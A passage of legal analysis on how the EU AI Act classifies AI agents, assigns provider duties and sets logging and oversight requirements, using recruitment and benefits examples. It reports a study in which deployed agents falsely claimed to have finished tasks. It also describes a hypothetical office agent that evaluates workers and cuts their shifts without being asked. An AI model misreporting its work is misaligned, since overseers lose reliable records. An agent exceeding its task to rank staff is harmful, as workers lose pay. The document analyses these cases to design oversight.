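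AFME wants profiling to count only when it materially influences a decision, and points out that the Court of Justice distinguished between types of profiling in Case C-634/21. But that case was about the separate data protection rule on automated decisions, and the word "always" in Article 6(3) leaves little room for such a distinction under the AI Act. AFME also asks for confirmation that a tool can extract and organise a borrower's financial data without profiling the borrower. This request is better supported because it follows from the Commission's own explanation.

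### Why a human approver does not change the class

An agent that ranks applicants stays within Annex III even if a recruiter approves the list, because human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose (paragraph 70 of the draft). If approval were enough, almost any provider could leave the high-risk class by adding an approval button. The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so having such oversight cannot take a system out of that class.

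Under paragraph 71, human involvement can help to show that an agent's task is procedural or preparatory, or that it improves finished work. Suppose a recruiter reads 200 applications and decides on each one, and an agent then looks for contradictions in the recruiter's notes. The agent can qualify under point (b) because the recruiter has already judged the applications. If the agent instead scores the applications and the recruiter approves the top twenty, the agent has done the judging, even if the recruiter spends just as long on the task.

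CDT Europe argues that some of the Commission's examples wrongly suggest that human oversight can take a system out of the high-risk class. According to CADE, CDT Europe wants more emphasis on automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too heavily on a system's output. The criticism is somewhat persuasive for the power-cut warning tool, which the Commission excludes partly because the grid operator decides what to do.

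By contrast, the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) argues in its *Statement* (2026) on the draft that decision-support tools under meaningful human oversight should generally not be high-risk, and that classification should take a system's autonomy into account. This would require a change in the law, because autonomy is not a criterion in Article 6 and Recital 53 expressly covers influence on decisions that people make.

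### Connected agents in the draft guidelines

Developers often divide a task between several agents. One might read documents, another evaluate the data, and a third send the result. If authorities had to classify each agent separately, a provider could avoid the high-risk rules by splitting one system into parts.

To prevent this, the European Commission proposes in paragraph 75 to treat several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. A part that would be exempt on its own loses its exemption if the combined system influences key aspects of a decision in a high-risk use. The Commission applies this to agentic systems as long as their linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

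Paragraph 76 limits the rule by letting a procedural or preparatory part keep the exemption if it is "genuinely separable" and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case. The European Commission also describes parts that are separable, go into service independently and do not contribute to a high-risk purpose. These are outside the high-risk rules altogether, so their providers do not need the exemption.

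In paragraph 90, the European Commission denies the exemption to a part of a complex system that materially influences an individual decision, "or" to a system that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems". The words after "or" do not mention influence or a high-risk purpose, so read literally, the paragraph denies the exemption to every part of every agentic system, even a part that only removes duplicates.

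That reading conflicts with the rest of the draft. It would make the words "as long as" in paragraph 75 pointless and prevent any part of an agentic system from using the exemption that paragraph 76 preserves. Paragraph 90 also cites paragraph 72, which concerns natural persons, not connected systems. The Commission almost certainly meant to cite paragraph 75, so paragraph 90 is most likely a careless summary of that paragraph.

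The Act gives a stronger reason to reject the literal reading. Article 6(3) has one absolute exception, for profiling, and guidelines cannot add another for agents. Paragraph 75 avoids this problem because it concerns what counts as "the AI system". If four agents work as one system, it makes sense to ask whether the whole system meets a condition for the exemption.

Law firms have mostly described the narrower rule. Cuatrecasas says the exemptions do not apply where a system, including an agentic one, is part of a larger system whose joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. Arthur Cox likewise limits the rule to linked actions that serve a high-risk purpose. Freshfields describes paragraph 76 as a limited carve-out. Gowling WLG advises that providers must assess multi-agent environments "end-to-end". This is sound advice under either reading, because a full assessment may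 still conclude that the whole system is exempt.

Business groups criticize both the rule and its wording. BSA argues that a company that makes a low-risk component could face the duties for high-risk systems because another company, outside its control, built the component into a high-risk tool. Paragraph 90 gives this concern some support, because it says that the component itself will be high-risk. Paragraph 75 is easier to defend, because it classifies the combined system and does not say that the component's maker becomes the provider of the whole system.

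DIHK calls "material influence" vague and notes that agents from different vendors now work alongside open-source components and rule-based tools. It also fears that a single finding of profiling could make every linked system high-risk. Under paragraph 75, that would be correct for agents that work as one system, but not for a separable tool that only exchanges data with them. BSA adds that "material influence" could extend to an entire business process, and that tests such as "genuinely separable" are unworkable for companies.

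AFME describes a bank's agent that retrieves documents, extracts facts, identifies missing items, consults internal policies and drafts a non-binding credit memo for a person to review. The agent does not score the applicant, recommend a result or set the terms of the loan, and any scoring model remains separate. AFME thinks this agent should not count as high-risk merely because it works within a credit process and can call many tools.

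That is convincing for everything except perhaps the memo. A memo that lists income, debts and missing papers prepares the loan officer's assessment. If the agent writes that the applicant's spending is "a concern", it has evaluated her, and the exemption no longer applies. Even a factual memo can influence the loan officer by leaving things out. AFME suggests considering logs of tool calls, access limits and human approval steps when deciding whether a part is separable. These are good evidence of what the agent did, but they do not reduce any influence the memo has on the loan officer.

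### A recruitment pipeline of four agents

Suppose an employer uses four agents to recruit staff. One collects applications, a second copies data from them into a database, a third ranks the candidates and a fourth books interviews. Recruitment is a listed use, so each agent that the provider intends for this purpose is high-risk unless it qualifies for the exemption or falls outside the listed use.

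| Agent | Class on its own | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Collects applications and removes exact duplicates | Probably exempt as a narrow procedural task | It discards applications that look unsuitable |
| Copies qualifications and dates into a database | Probably exempt as a narrow procedural task | It adds a judgement, such as "changes jobs often" |
| Ranks candidates | High-risk, because it evaluates and profiles people | It stops evaluating candidates |
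| Invites the people a recruiter has chosen and finds a time | Probably exempt as a narrow procedural task, or outside the listed use | It chooses whom to invite |

If a firm sells the four agents as one product that takes an employer from application to interview, the whole product is high-risk under paragraph 75. The collecting and copying agents lose their exemption because they supply data for the ranking. It makes sense to test the agents together, because if the copying agent misses a candidate's degree, the ranking agent will place her too low. Losing the exemption may still seem harsh for the copying agent, since its task is close to the first example in Recital 53.

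Suppose the firm removes the ranking agent, and a recruiter reads the applications and chooses whom to interview. The three remaining agents are still connected, but they do not evaluate anyone. The product can be exempt under paragraph 75, but under the literal reading of paragraph 90, each agent would be high-risk simply because it belongs to an agentic system. No risk to applicants seems to justify that result.

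Removing the ranking agent is not always enough to qualify for the exemption. The copying agent might list applicants by years of experience, and the booking agent might fill ten interview slots from the top of the list. Neither agent has a ranking task in its documentation, but together they determine who gets an interview. Paragraph 75 is most useful for this kind of product, because the provider could otherwise claim the exemption for every part.

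The booking agent's position is different if another firm sells it separately. If that firm offers it as a general calendar tool and its documents consistently limit it to scheduling, the agent is probably outside Annex III. If the firm advertises it to recruiters for booking interviews, it is safer for the firm to claim the exemption. Either way, the agent should keep its own classification when an employer connects it to a high-risk ranking agent, as long as it only receives a list of names and returns confirmed times.

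Whether the booking agent is separable depends on whether its work feeds into the assessment of candidates, not on whether it has a separate price or contract. If it reads the ranking to give the best candidates the earliest slots, it depends on the high-risk system and may affect who is still under consideration when the employer decides. It also stops being separable if it reports that a candidate took three days to reply and the ranking agent lowers her score.

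### What a provider must record and register

The provider and deployers of an exempt agent do not have to meet the high-risk duties. But Article 6(4) requires the provider to document its assessment before the agent goes on the market or into service, and to register itself and the agent in the EU database. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) kept both requirements but shortened the registration.

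The European Commission says that the assessment should:

- describe the agent's intended purpose;
- explain why the agent falls under Annex III;
- state which condition it meets, and why;
- explain why it does not profile people.

The provider of the booking agent could write in its assessment that the agent schedules interviews for candidates a recruiter has already chosen, that recruitment is a listed use, and that finding a time is a narrow procedural task. It could add that the agent has access to names and calendars but not to CVs or scores. The provider must be able to give the assessment to a market surveillance authority at any time. AFME has asked for examples of the technical evidence that providers can rely on. For an agent, the obvious examples are its access settings, its logs, and tests that show what it does with personal data.

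A provider that claims the exemption states in writing that its agent has a use listed in Annex III. If an authority later rejects the claim, the provider will find it hard to argue that Annex III never applied. Providers therefore have some reason to argue from the start that an agent is outside Annex III, since they would then need neither an assessment under Article 6(4) nor registration. That argument is reasonable for a general calendar agent, but much riskier for a product called "Interview Scheduler".

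Providers no longer have to summarise why the agent is exempt or list the Member States where it is available, because the European Union deleted both items from the registration form in Section B of Annex VIII. They must still give their contact details, the agent's name and intended purpose, the condition they rely on for the exemption and whether the agent is still on the market. The European Commission encourages deployers to check the database before they buy. An employer can confirm there that a provider relies on the condition for narrow procedural tasks, but it will have to ask the provider for the reasons.

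Providers are likely to make honest mistakes while the test remains this uncertain. BSA has asked for a transition period in which authorities do not treat such mistakes as circumvention, and DIHK wants to reserve sanctions for deliberate misrepresentation. The draft guidelines mention penalties only for providers that misclassify a system to get around the high-risk rules, but the Commission does not explain how authorities should distinguish them from providers that misread the exemption.

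The European Union did not postpone Article 49, which contains the registration duty. The duty has no practical effect yet, because a provider registers an agent only after concluding that the agent is exempt under Article 6(3), which applies from 2 December 2027. A provider that releases an exempt agent after that date must first assess and register it. The provider should also repeat the assessment before giving the agent a new tool or new data, because access to the ranking, for example, could be enough to end the booking agent's exemption.

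## Who is the provider when an agent is adapted or repurposed

A recruitment agent may combine a model from one developer, a CV-reading tool from another firm and the vendor's own software, and the employer that buys it may then adapt it. The vendor is normally the agent's provider at first, but Article 25 can transfer that role, along with most of the duties for high-risk systems, to another firm in the chain, including the employer.

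In a footnote to the draft guidelines, the European Commission says it is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, with more detail on when responsibility moves. The Article 25 guidelines do not appear to be out as of early December 2026, so for now the answers depend on the Act's wording and on commentary.

### Three ways to become the provider

Article 25(1) applies to distributors, importers, deployers and any other third party. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the Commission's online copy of the amended text, such a firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

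- puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
- makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk afterwards;
- changes the intended purpose of a system not classified as high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

A consultancy that buys a finished recruitment agent and sells it under its own brand therefore becomes the provider, even if it doesn't change the code. The branding rule allows the consultancy and the original vendor to agree by contract that the vendor keeps the provider's obligations. The other two rules don't allow this. An employer that changes an agent's purpose can pay the vendor to do the compliance work, but the employer is still the provider.

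Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives an example of a substantial modification. A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department then uses the system to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If the original provider did not anticipate these changes in its assessment, they are likely to be substantial, and the retailer becomes the provider.

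A system's purpose can change without any technical change to the original system. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company licenses a general chat system and builds a recruiting tool on top of it. The tool sends the chat system a job description and a batch of CVs with fixed instructions, and returns a ranked shortlist. The company is the provider of a high-risk system because it has applied a general system to a listed use.

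Article 25(3) adds a rule for products. A lift manufacturer that sells a high-risk safety agent with its lifts, under its own name, is the agent's provider even if a software firm wrote the agent. This rule covers only products in Section A of Annex I. None of Article 25 applies to factory robots and other Section B products, because it is not on the short list of articles that apply to them. Machinery law has its own definition of substantial modification.

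### An instruction to rank staff for dismissal

Suppose an employer licenses a general office agent for all its staff. The head of HR tells the agent in writing to read the appraisals, attendance records and complaints for sixty warehouse workers and rank the workers for dismissal. The agent already has access to the files and produces the list. Ranking staff for dismissal is a listed use under point 4(b) of Annex III, and the exemption for minor tasks does not apply because the agent profiles the workers.

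It is debatable whether the employer has changed the agent's "intended purpose". Article 3(12) defines that purpose as the use the provider specifies in its own materials, which do not include a customer's instruction. On a strict reading, the employer has misused the agent without changing its intended purpose.

Under that reading, the rule on changed purposes would almost never apply. The rule lists deployers among those who can change a system's purpose, but deployers can rarely change the vendor's sales materials. It also expressly includes general-purpose AI systems, which customers repurpose mainly through instructions. It makes more sense to look at the use the employer specified for itself. DLA Piper goes further and says that the user of a multi-purpose system, rather than its provider, defines the intended purpose. As a general statement this conflicts with Article 3(12), but it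 fairly describes what happens when a customer puts a general agent to a listed use.

It is less certain whether one instruction is enough to make a deployer a provider. Schnurr considers a company whose HR staff screen candidates themselves but use a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills, and finds it unclear whether the company becomes a provider. A low threshold could turn many deployers into providers, which would fit badly with the Act's aim of being proportionate to risk.

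The dismissal ranking is a stronger case for treating the employer as a provider than the CV summaries are, because the agent evaluates the workers and the employer uses the result to decide whom to dismiss. The Act sets no minimum number of uses, and one instruction can lead to many dismissals. However, the provider's duties assume that somebody designs a product, tests it and then puts it into service, and typing an instruction doesn't fit that description well. The better view is that the agent's purpose changes when the employer adopts the ranking as a way of choosing whom to dismiss. The case for treating the employer as a provider is weak if a junior manager tries the same instruction against company policy and nobody uses the list.

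Who holds the provider's duties also depends on how the vendor described the agent.

| The vendor's documents | Provider of the ranking system | Help the vendor owes under Article 25(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly exclude staff evaluation and all other high-risk uses | Probably the employer | None |
| Describe email, scheduling and drafting, and never mention staff decisions | Probably the employer, but the draft guidelines leave room to argue that it is the vendor | Information, technical access and assistance, if the employer is the provider |
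| Present the agent as suitable for any office task | The vendor, under the draft guidelines | None, because the vendor is still the provider |

The rule on changed purposes covers only a system that "has not been classified as high-risk", so it does not apply if the agent was already high-risk because the vendor sold it for any task. "Classified" is best read as "correctly classified under Article 6", because a vendor should not be able to pass its duties to a customer by making a mistake in its own favour. The wording also gives some support to a more literal reading, under which an employer would take over the duties if the vendor had wrongly treated the agent as ordinary office software and nobody had classified it as high-risk.

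An employer that becomes the provider could hardly meet its duties in time. Before using the system, it would have to manage the risks, document the system, test its accuracy and complete a conformity assessment. The employer does not know how the model was trained and has no evidence that the ranking reflects performance rather than something else, such as sick leave. It also cannot stop the vendor from altering a hosted agent soon after the assessment. A large employer with the vendor's help might manage to assess a fixed version of the agent over several months. Most employers would do better to make the choice without AI, or to buy a system that its provider has already assessed for this use.

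The original provider may never learn that a customer has modified its system. Schnurr notes that the Act does not appear to require the customer to report the change. It is also unclear whether providers must watch for such changes, which would be difficult for a firm with thousands of customers who access its system through their own software.

### What the first provider owes

Once the employer takes over, the vendor stops being the provider of "that specific AI system", although it remains the provider of the same agent for its other customers. Article 25(2) requires it to cooperate closely with the new provider and to supply the information, technical access and assistance that compliance requires. In July 2026 the European Union added three specific items, which apply where relevant:

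- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

For the dismissal ranking, the vendor might have to warn the employer that the agent often overlooks scanned documents, and provide a test account where the employer can try it on old, anonymised appraisals. The documentation may be a problem, because the vendor may never have written it in the form the Act prescribes. The vendor may only have to hand over what exists, as "making available" suggests, or it may have to write more so that the documentation is "sufficient to assess compliance".

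The vendor does not have to provide this help if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its agent into a high-risk system. Such an exclusion also keeps the vendor's agent out of the high-risk class. A customer who ignores it takes on the provider's duties with little of the information needed to meet them. This is harsh, but it follows from the customer's choice to go against the vendor's stated terms, and it gives employers good reason to read those terms.

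Schnurr notes that the Act does not specify what form the exclusion must take or whether the vendor must back it with technical safeguards. The Commission's draft requires concrete and consistent limits in the assessment of whether an agent is high-risk, and it would be strange for an authority to accept a vaguer exclusion here.

The exception is also carelessly drafted. It sets aside the whole paragraph, including the sentence that ends the vendor's role as provider. Read literally, a vendor that excluded high-risk uses would remain a provider, while one that said nothing would not. The rest of the exception mentions only cooperation and documents, so the legislators almost certainly meant to remove only the duty to help. The vendor of a recruitment agent that is already high-risk cannot use the exception, since nobody can change that agent into a high-risk system.

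### Agreements with suppliers of models and tools

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk agent and each supplier of its parts to agree in writing what information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models are not, even if they publish their models under an open licence. A firm that downloads such a model may therefore need an agreement with a developer it has never dealt with.

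The amended paragraph of Article 25 expressly includes suppliers of an "AI model". *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in March 2026, before Parliament began negotiating with the member states, its officials provisionally agreed to extend the cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. The amended article, however, contains no penalty of its own.

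Written agreements are hard to arrange for agents that choose services while they run. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, gives the example of an agent that calls an online search engine. The search engine's operator may not know that a high-risk system is using it. Even if the search engine is free to use, it is not necessarily open-source. Similarly, a model developer may have a contract only with an intermediate software firm, not with the provider of the finished agent.

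Schnurr proposes that duties follow existing contracts. The provider would make agreements with its direct suppliers, and each would obtain what it needs from its own suppliers. A supplier would have duties only if it had a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. It could also rule out high-risk use in its terms, unless its marketing or conduct showed that it had accepted that use.

The chain of contracts is practical, but the opt-out would narrow the law considerably, because Article 25(4) contains no such exception. The opt-out would also suit large suppliers. CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, acknowledges support or input for the series from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though it says the views are the author's own. Until the Commission gives guidance, a provider can reduce the problem by restricting a high-risk agent to a fixed list of services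 that the provider has agreements with. This makes the agent less flexible but easier to test.

It is also unclear whether a vendor exempt from the duty to help under Article 25(2) could still owe help as a supplier under Article 25(4). One reading is that the answer depends on how the customer uses the agent. The employer in the dismissal example uses the vendor's whole agent unchanged, so Article 25(2), the specific rule on repurposed systems, should apply, and the vendor would owe no help. If the employer instead builds its own HR program and uses the agent as one component, it has a better claim to a written agreement under Article 25(4).

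A firm can separately become the provider of a new model by modifying a general-purpose one. Under the Commission's test, described in Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), this happens if the modification takes about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Writing an instruction or connecting a tool involves no training, so neither makes an employer a model provider.

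*Ahead of the Curve*, a June 2025 report by the non-profit The Future Society, examines the whole chain from model developers to deployers. Staes-Polet (2025) presented the research in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* and explained that the Act regulates both the models and the agents built on them. The report proposes four groups of measures (also discussed on the podcast The Digital Transformation Playbook): risk assessment, transparency tools, technical controls on deployment, and human oversight. Model developers are particularly responsible because they build the basic safeguards, which system providers then adapt to a particular use and deployers apply in daily work. For example, a developer could make it possible to interrupt the model mid-task, a vendor could decide which recruitment steps need approval, and an employer could train the staff who approve them.

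This is a sensible account of who is best placed to do what, since an employer cannot easily add a safeguard that the model does not support. But it is looser than Article 25, which puts all the provider duties for a high-risk system on one firm and requires the others to help.

Since the report came out, the Commission has received a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, and legislators have added models to Article 25(4) and postponed the high-risk duties. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that the code recognises risks that arise only when agents interact, even if no single output is harmful. It does not explain how to reduce those risks or specify whether model developers are responsible for them.

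### New tools, memory and models

Agents also change after release even when no customer repurposes them. Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose the provider assessed. The system then counts as new and needs another assessment. A vendor that made the change remains the provider and carries out that assessment, while a customer that made it becomes the provider.

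The definition compares a system with its earlier assessment, so it does not suit an office agent that was never high-risk and never assessed. A new tool matters for that agent only if it brings a listed use within the agent's intended purpose.

Adding a tool to a high-risk recruitment agent is probably a substantial modification if the tool lets the agent send rejections that a recruiter used to send, because this weakens human oversight. Adding a tool that exports the same results as a spreadsheet probably is not. Schnurr draws a similar line from the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product law: a change is substantial if it goes beyond what the first risk assessment covered, or increases an existing danger or creates a new one, so that the product needs further safeguards.

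Replacing the underlying model is a harder case because it can change which applicants rank highest even if average accuracy improves. The vendor can prepare by stating in its assessment that it will switch only to models that pass the same tests for accuracy and bias. It is not yet clear whether authorities will accept such a plan for a model that did not exist when the assessment was done. If the model's developer replaces a hosted model without warning, the wording of Article 25 could make the developer a third party that has modified a high-risk system. That would be a strange result, since the developer may not know the agent exists. A vendor can avoid the question by using a fixed version of the model or by requiring advance notice in its written agreement with the developer.

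Under Article 43(4), a system can keep learning after release without a new assessment if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them. This rule should apply to an agent that keeps notes on recruiters' past choices, because it learns in the ordinary sense even though its model stays the same. But if the notes lead the agent to favour graduates of two universities, that change is exempt from a new assessment only if it stays within limits that the provider set and assessed beforehand.

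Customers can also change an agent through its settings. In one of Schnurr's variants, an employer uses vendor-supplied controls to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The vendor should assess the full range of those controls, because otherwise a customer might become a provider by changing a setting.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced. This is convincing for an agent whose provider keeps no record of its tools, memory and model versions, because nobody can compare it with the system the provider assessed. The conclusion does not rule out agents that change in ways the provider records and tests.

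Small updates can add up to a large change even if none is substantial alone. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider periodic reviews of a whole series of updates, while acknowledging the extra burden. Reviews of a single system would still miss some changes. In Schnurr's hospital example, a vendor recalibrates a system that scores patients' risk before surgery, as its assessment allowed. A separate alarm system on the ward uses those scores to set the sensitivity of its alerts. The alarm may now work less well, although nobody has altered it and neither system has clearly undergone a substantial modification.

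### When an agent becomes a new system

These cases raise the old philosophical question of how much a thing can change and still be the same thing. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the Act contains an implicit answer. In Ferrario's framework, an AI system remains the same if it keeps the same function, has the same requirements for working properly, such as accuracy and fairness, and meets them at the same level. The conformity assessment sets the baseline, monitoring checks the system against it, and the law treats the system as new after a substantial modification.

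Ferrario applies this test to a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority. During an outbreak, the provider retrains the system every night for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers make further changes. The provider insists that the system is the same because its accuracy is stable. Under Ferrario's test, the requirements for its proper working have changed, so it is probably a different system unless the provider had planned for the changes. But the test does not determine who is responsible for the new system. Under Article 25, that depends on whose changes were substantial, which may be hard to establish when two organisations alter a system in the same month.

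Ferrario's framework works less well for general agents. It treats a system's technical function as equivalent to its intended purpose, but Ferrario accepts that this needs care with generative AI. If an office agent starts ranking staff for dismissal, its technical function is still to read files and produce text, but its legal purpose has changed. Ferrario therefore recommends that providers describe purposes more precisely and list the uses they do not allow. This would help with predictable changes, but Ferrario considers it unworkable in practice to anticipate every permissible change.

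Ferrario also proposes combining accuracy, safety, fairness and other measures into one overall level, and reassessing a system when it falls into a lower broad band. This would stop minor fluctuations from triggering repeated assessments. It could not replace the legal test, though, because a recruitment agent that became more accurate but less fair might stay in the same band while no longer meeting one of the Act's requirements.

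Ferrario also criticizes the Act for having no test for whether two stand-alone high-risk systems on sale at the same time are the same system. Suppose three consultancies sell the same recruitment agent under their own brands, and one of them finds that it marks down applicants who have taken parental leave. Each consultancy may be a separate provider with its own records, and an authority would have to work out whether the problem also affects the other two products.

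### Listed uses that nobody chose

An agent can also end up in a listed use through the steps it takes towards a harmless goal. For example, a warehouse manager might ask an office agent to cut overtime costs by a tenth. The agent could then read the shift records, work out who takes longest to pack an order and propose ending four contracts, even though the manager never asked it to evaluate anyone.

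Schnurr considers the rule on changed purposes poorly suited to this situation, because the use comes from the agent's own behaviour rather than a decision to deploy it that way. Under the draft guidelines, the vendor is still responsible if it sold the agent for any office task. If the vendor excluded staff evaluation, a manager who rejects the proposal has not changed the agent's purpose, but one who uses the proposal to decide whose contract to end has adopted the listed use. The employer is then in much the same position as if it had ordered the ranking.

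It is hardest to tell who is responsible when the agent doesn't show how it reached its result. For example, it might give the slowest workers fewer shifts while the manager sees only the finished rota. Neither the vendor nor the employer intended the agent to evaluate workers, so it is difficult to say that anyone has become the provider of a high-risk system, even though the workers lose pay. An authority could argue that the employer accepted whatever method the agent chose by giving it both the goal and the personnel records. The Act gives this argument little support for the first rota, but the argument becomes much stronger if the employer notices the pattern and leaves the agent running. An employer can avoid most of this uncertainty by not giving a shift-planning agent access to individual performance data.

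## What providers of high-risk agents must do

Articles 8 to 15 set requirements for a high-risk agent, while Article 17 and several later articles set duties for the firm that provides it. These rules are written for AI systems in general and do not mention agents. They are harder to meet for agents, which act in many steps, use other firms' tools and may handle the same case differently each time. For machinery and the other products in Section B of Annex I, separate product laws apply instead.

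Suppose a software firm sells a city an agent that checks housing benefit claims. The agent reads the application and the claimant's documents, looks up their income in a tax register, emails them about missing papers, calculates the entitlement and recommends a decision to an official. The agent is high-risk under point 5(a) of Annex III, and the exemption for minor tasks does not apply because it assesses the claimant's economic situation.

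*AI Agents Under EU Law* contains the most detailed plan for such a provider, in twelve steps. The provider first works out how many AI systems its product contains, who is responsible for the underlying model and whether the product is high-risk. It then sets up a quality system, manages risks, governs its data, designs logs and human oversight, and secures the agent. After checking which other EU laws apply, it assesses conformity and monitors the agent in use. Counting the systems is especially important for agents, because an agent that delegates work to three others may be one AI system or four, depending on whether the provider also sells the parts separately. The number of systems determines how many assessments the provider must carry out.

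### Risk management and data

Under Article 9, the provider must identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and keep doing so for as long as the agent is in use. It must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and pay attention to children and other vulnerable groups. It should remove risks through design where that is technically feasible, before relying on controls or warnings.

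An agent's risks come from its actions as well as its answers. The benefits agent could refuse a family that qualifies, or email one claimant's bank statement to another. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends setting an "automation boundary", which specifies what the agent may do alone, what a person must confirm, and when the agent must refer a case to someone. This fits Article 9 well because the boundary addresses risk through the system's design rather than through a warning.

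The paper also points out that most engineering teams lack expertise in fundamental rights. An engineer might design an agent to close a claim after fourteen days without a reply, but a welfare lawyer would ask what happens if the claimant is in hospital.

Article 10 covers the data used to train, validate and test the system. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. The provider must also look for biases and address them. These requirements are hard to meet for a firm that builds an agent on someone else's language model, because it has probably never seen the model's training data.

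The amended Article 10(1) applies to training, validation and testing data "whenever such data sets are used". On a strict reading, this includes data used by the model's developer, so few agents built on commercial models could comply. A more workable reading covers only the data the agent's provider used itself, for example to adapt the model or test the agent. The Act does not settle this, so the provider should at least ask the developer for information about the data it used, under their written agreement.

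Other data can easily cause mistakes but falls outside Article 10. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters". A table of benefit rates that the agent looks up while working does not fit that definition. If the table is out of date, the agent will miscalculate claims, so the provider must deal with this risk under the Act's risk management and accuracy requirements.

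Testing for bias may require sensitive data, such as which past claimants were disabled. In July 2026, the European Union moved the permission to use such data into a new Article 4a. A provider may use the data only where strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The provider must also restrict access to the data and delete it once the bias has been corrected. Providers should also be careful with past decisions, because if officials used to treat disabled claimants more harshly, an agent that matches those decisions perfectly will do the same.

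### Documentation and logs

The provider must write the technical documentation before release and keep it up to date (Article 11). Annex IV lists the contents, which include the system's design, the test results, the oversight measures and any changes planned in advance. For an agent, a useful description would also list each tool and its permissions, the standing instructions, the model version and what the agent can remember between cases. A provider that changes any of these every week needs a record of each version.

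Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically. The logs must help identify when the system may present a risk or may have undergone a substantial modification, and they must support monitoring after release. Under Article 19, the provider must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months may be too short for decisions about benefits, since an appeal can take longer.

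Suppose the agent recommends refusing a claim because the household earns too much, and the claimant appeals. A reviewer should be able to reconstruct:

- which documents and register entries the agent read, and when;
- which version of the benefit rules, the model and the standing instructions it used;
- each tool it called, what it sent and what came back, including failed attempts;
- anything it took from memory or from another agent;
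- what the official saw, and whether the official changed the recommendation.

With these records, the reviewer might find that the tax register timed out and the agent used last year's income instead. A log containing only the final recommendation would not show the mistake.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* says the logs must also show why the agent chose one tool over another or abandoned a plan. It says no current agent framework, naming LangChain, CrewAI and AutoGen, produces records good enough for Article 12, but it does not describe testing them. Its reading is stricter than the Act's wording, which refers to recording "events" and to traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. A provider can record every event around a decision without being able to explain the model's internal reasoning. The reviewer of the benefits claim mainly needs the income figure, its source and the rule the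 agent applied.

The paper's warning about agents' reports of their own work is more persuasive. It cites a study in which Shapira and colleagues deliberately tried to make deployed agents fail, and some agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. The paper gives no failure rate, but the finding is still a good reason to take log entries from the mail server and the tax register rather than from the agent's summary. If the agent notes that it asked for a missing payslip, the mail server's log will show whether the email was sent.

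Detailed logs create a privacy problem because they can become a second copy of every claimant's file. The provider can reduce the problem by logging a reference to a bank statement instead of a copy, as long as the reviewer can still retrieve the version the agent read.

### Instructions for the city

Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider's instructions must cover the agent's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures, and explain how to collect and read the logs. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well the agent performs for particular groups of people.

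The city needs accuracy figures for each group of claimants as well as an overall figure. If the agent is right about 97% of employees but only 85% of self-employed claimants, officials should know to check the self-employed claimants more carefully. They also need to know which actions the agent takes alone, and which settings the city can change without making the agent different from the system the provider assessed.

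Many developers currently publish little about the safety of their agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, which documents 30 agent products. Fewer than 20% of their developers disclosed formal safety policies, and fewer than 10% reported external safety evaluations. Some may have run tests without disclosing them. A provider that builds a high-risk agent from such a product will still have to get the missing information or produce it.

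### When a person must be able to stop the agent

Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt "in a safe state".

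The Act does not require a person to approve every step of the benefits agent's work. Looking up a register entry affects nobody until somebody uses the result. An official should decide before the agent sends a refusal letter or stops a payment, because either can leave a family without a home. The official also needs a way to stop all the agent's work at once, for instance after noticing that the agent has recommended refusing forty claims from the same street.

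A safe state for software that handles claims is different from a safe state for a machine. Switching the agent off halfway through a review should not cancel a payment or lose the date of an application. The provider could design the agent so that, when it is switched off, existing payments continue, open claims pass to a person and no queued email goes out.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* distinguishes between oversight after an action, oversight during it, and continuous oversight of the whole system. It concludes that checking afterwards is not enough if an action is irreversible and the remaining risk would be unacceptable. To keep approvals from delaying everything, it proposes pausing only the steps that depend on a pending human decision. While an official decides whether a loan from a relative counts as income, the benefits agent could keep checking the rental contract but could not calculate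 the award.

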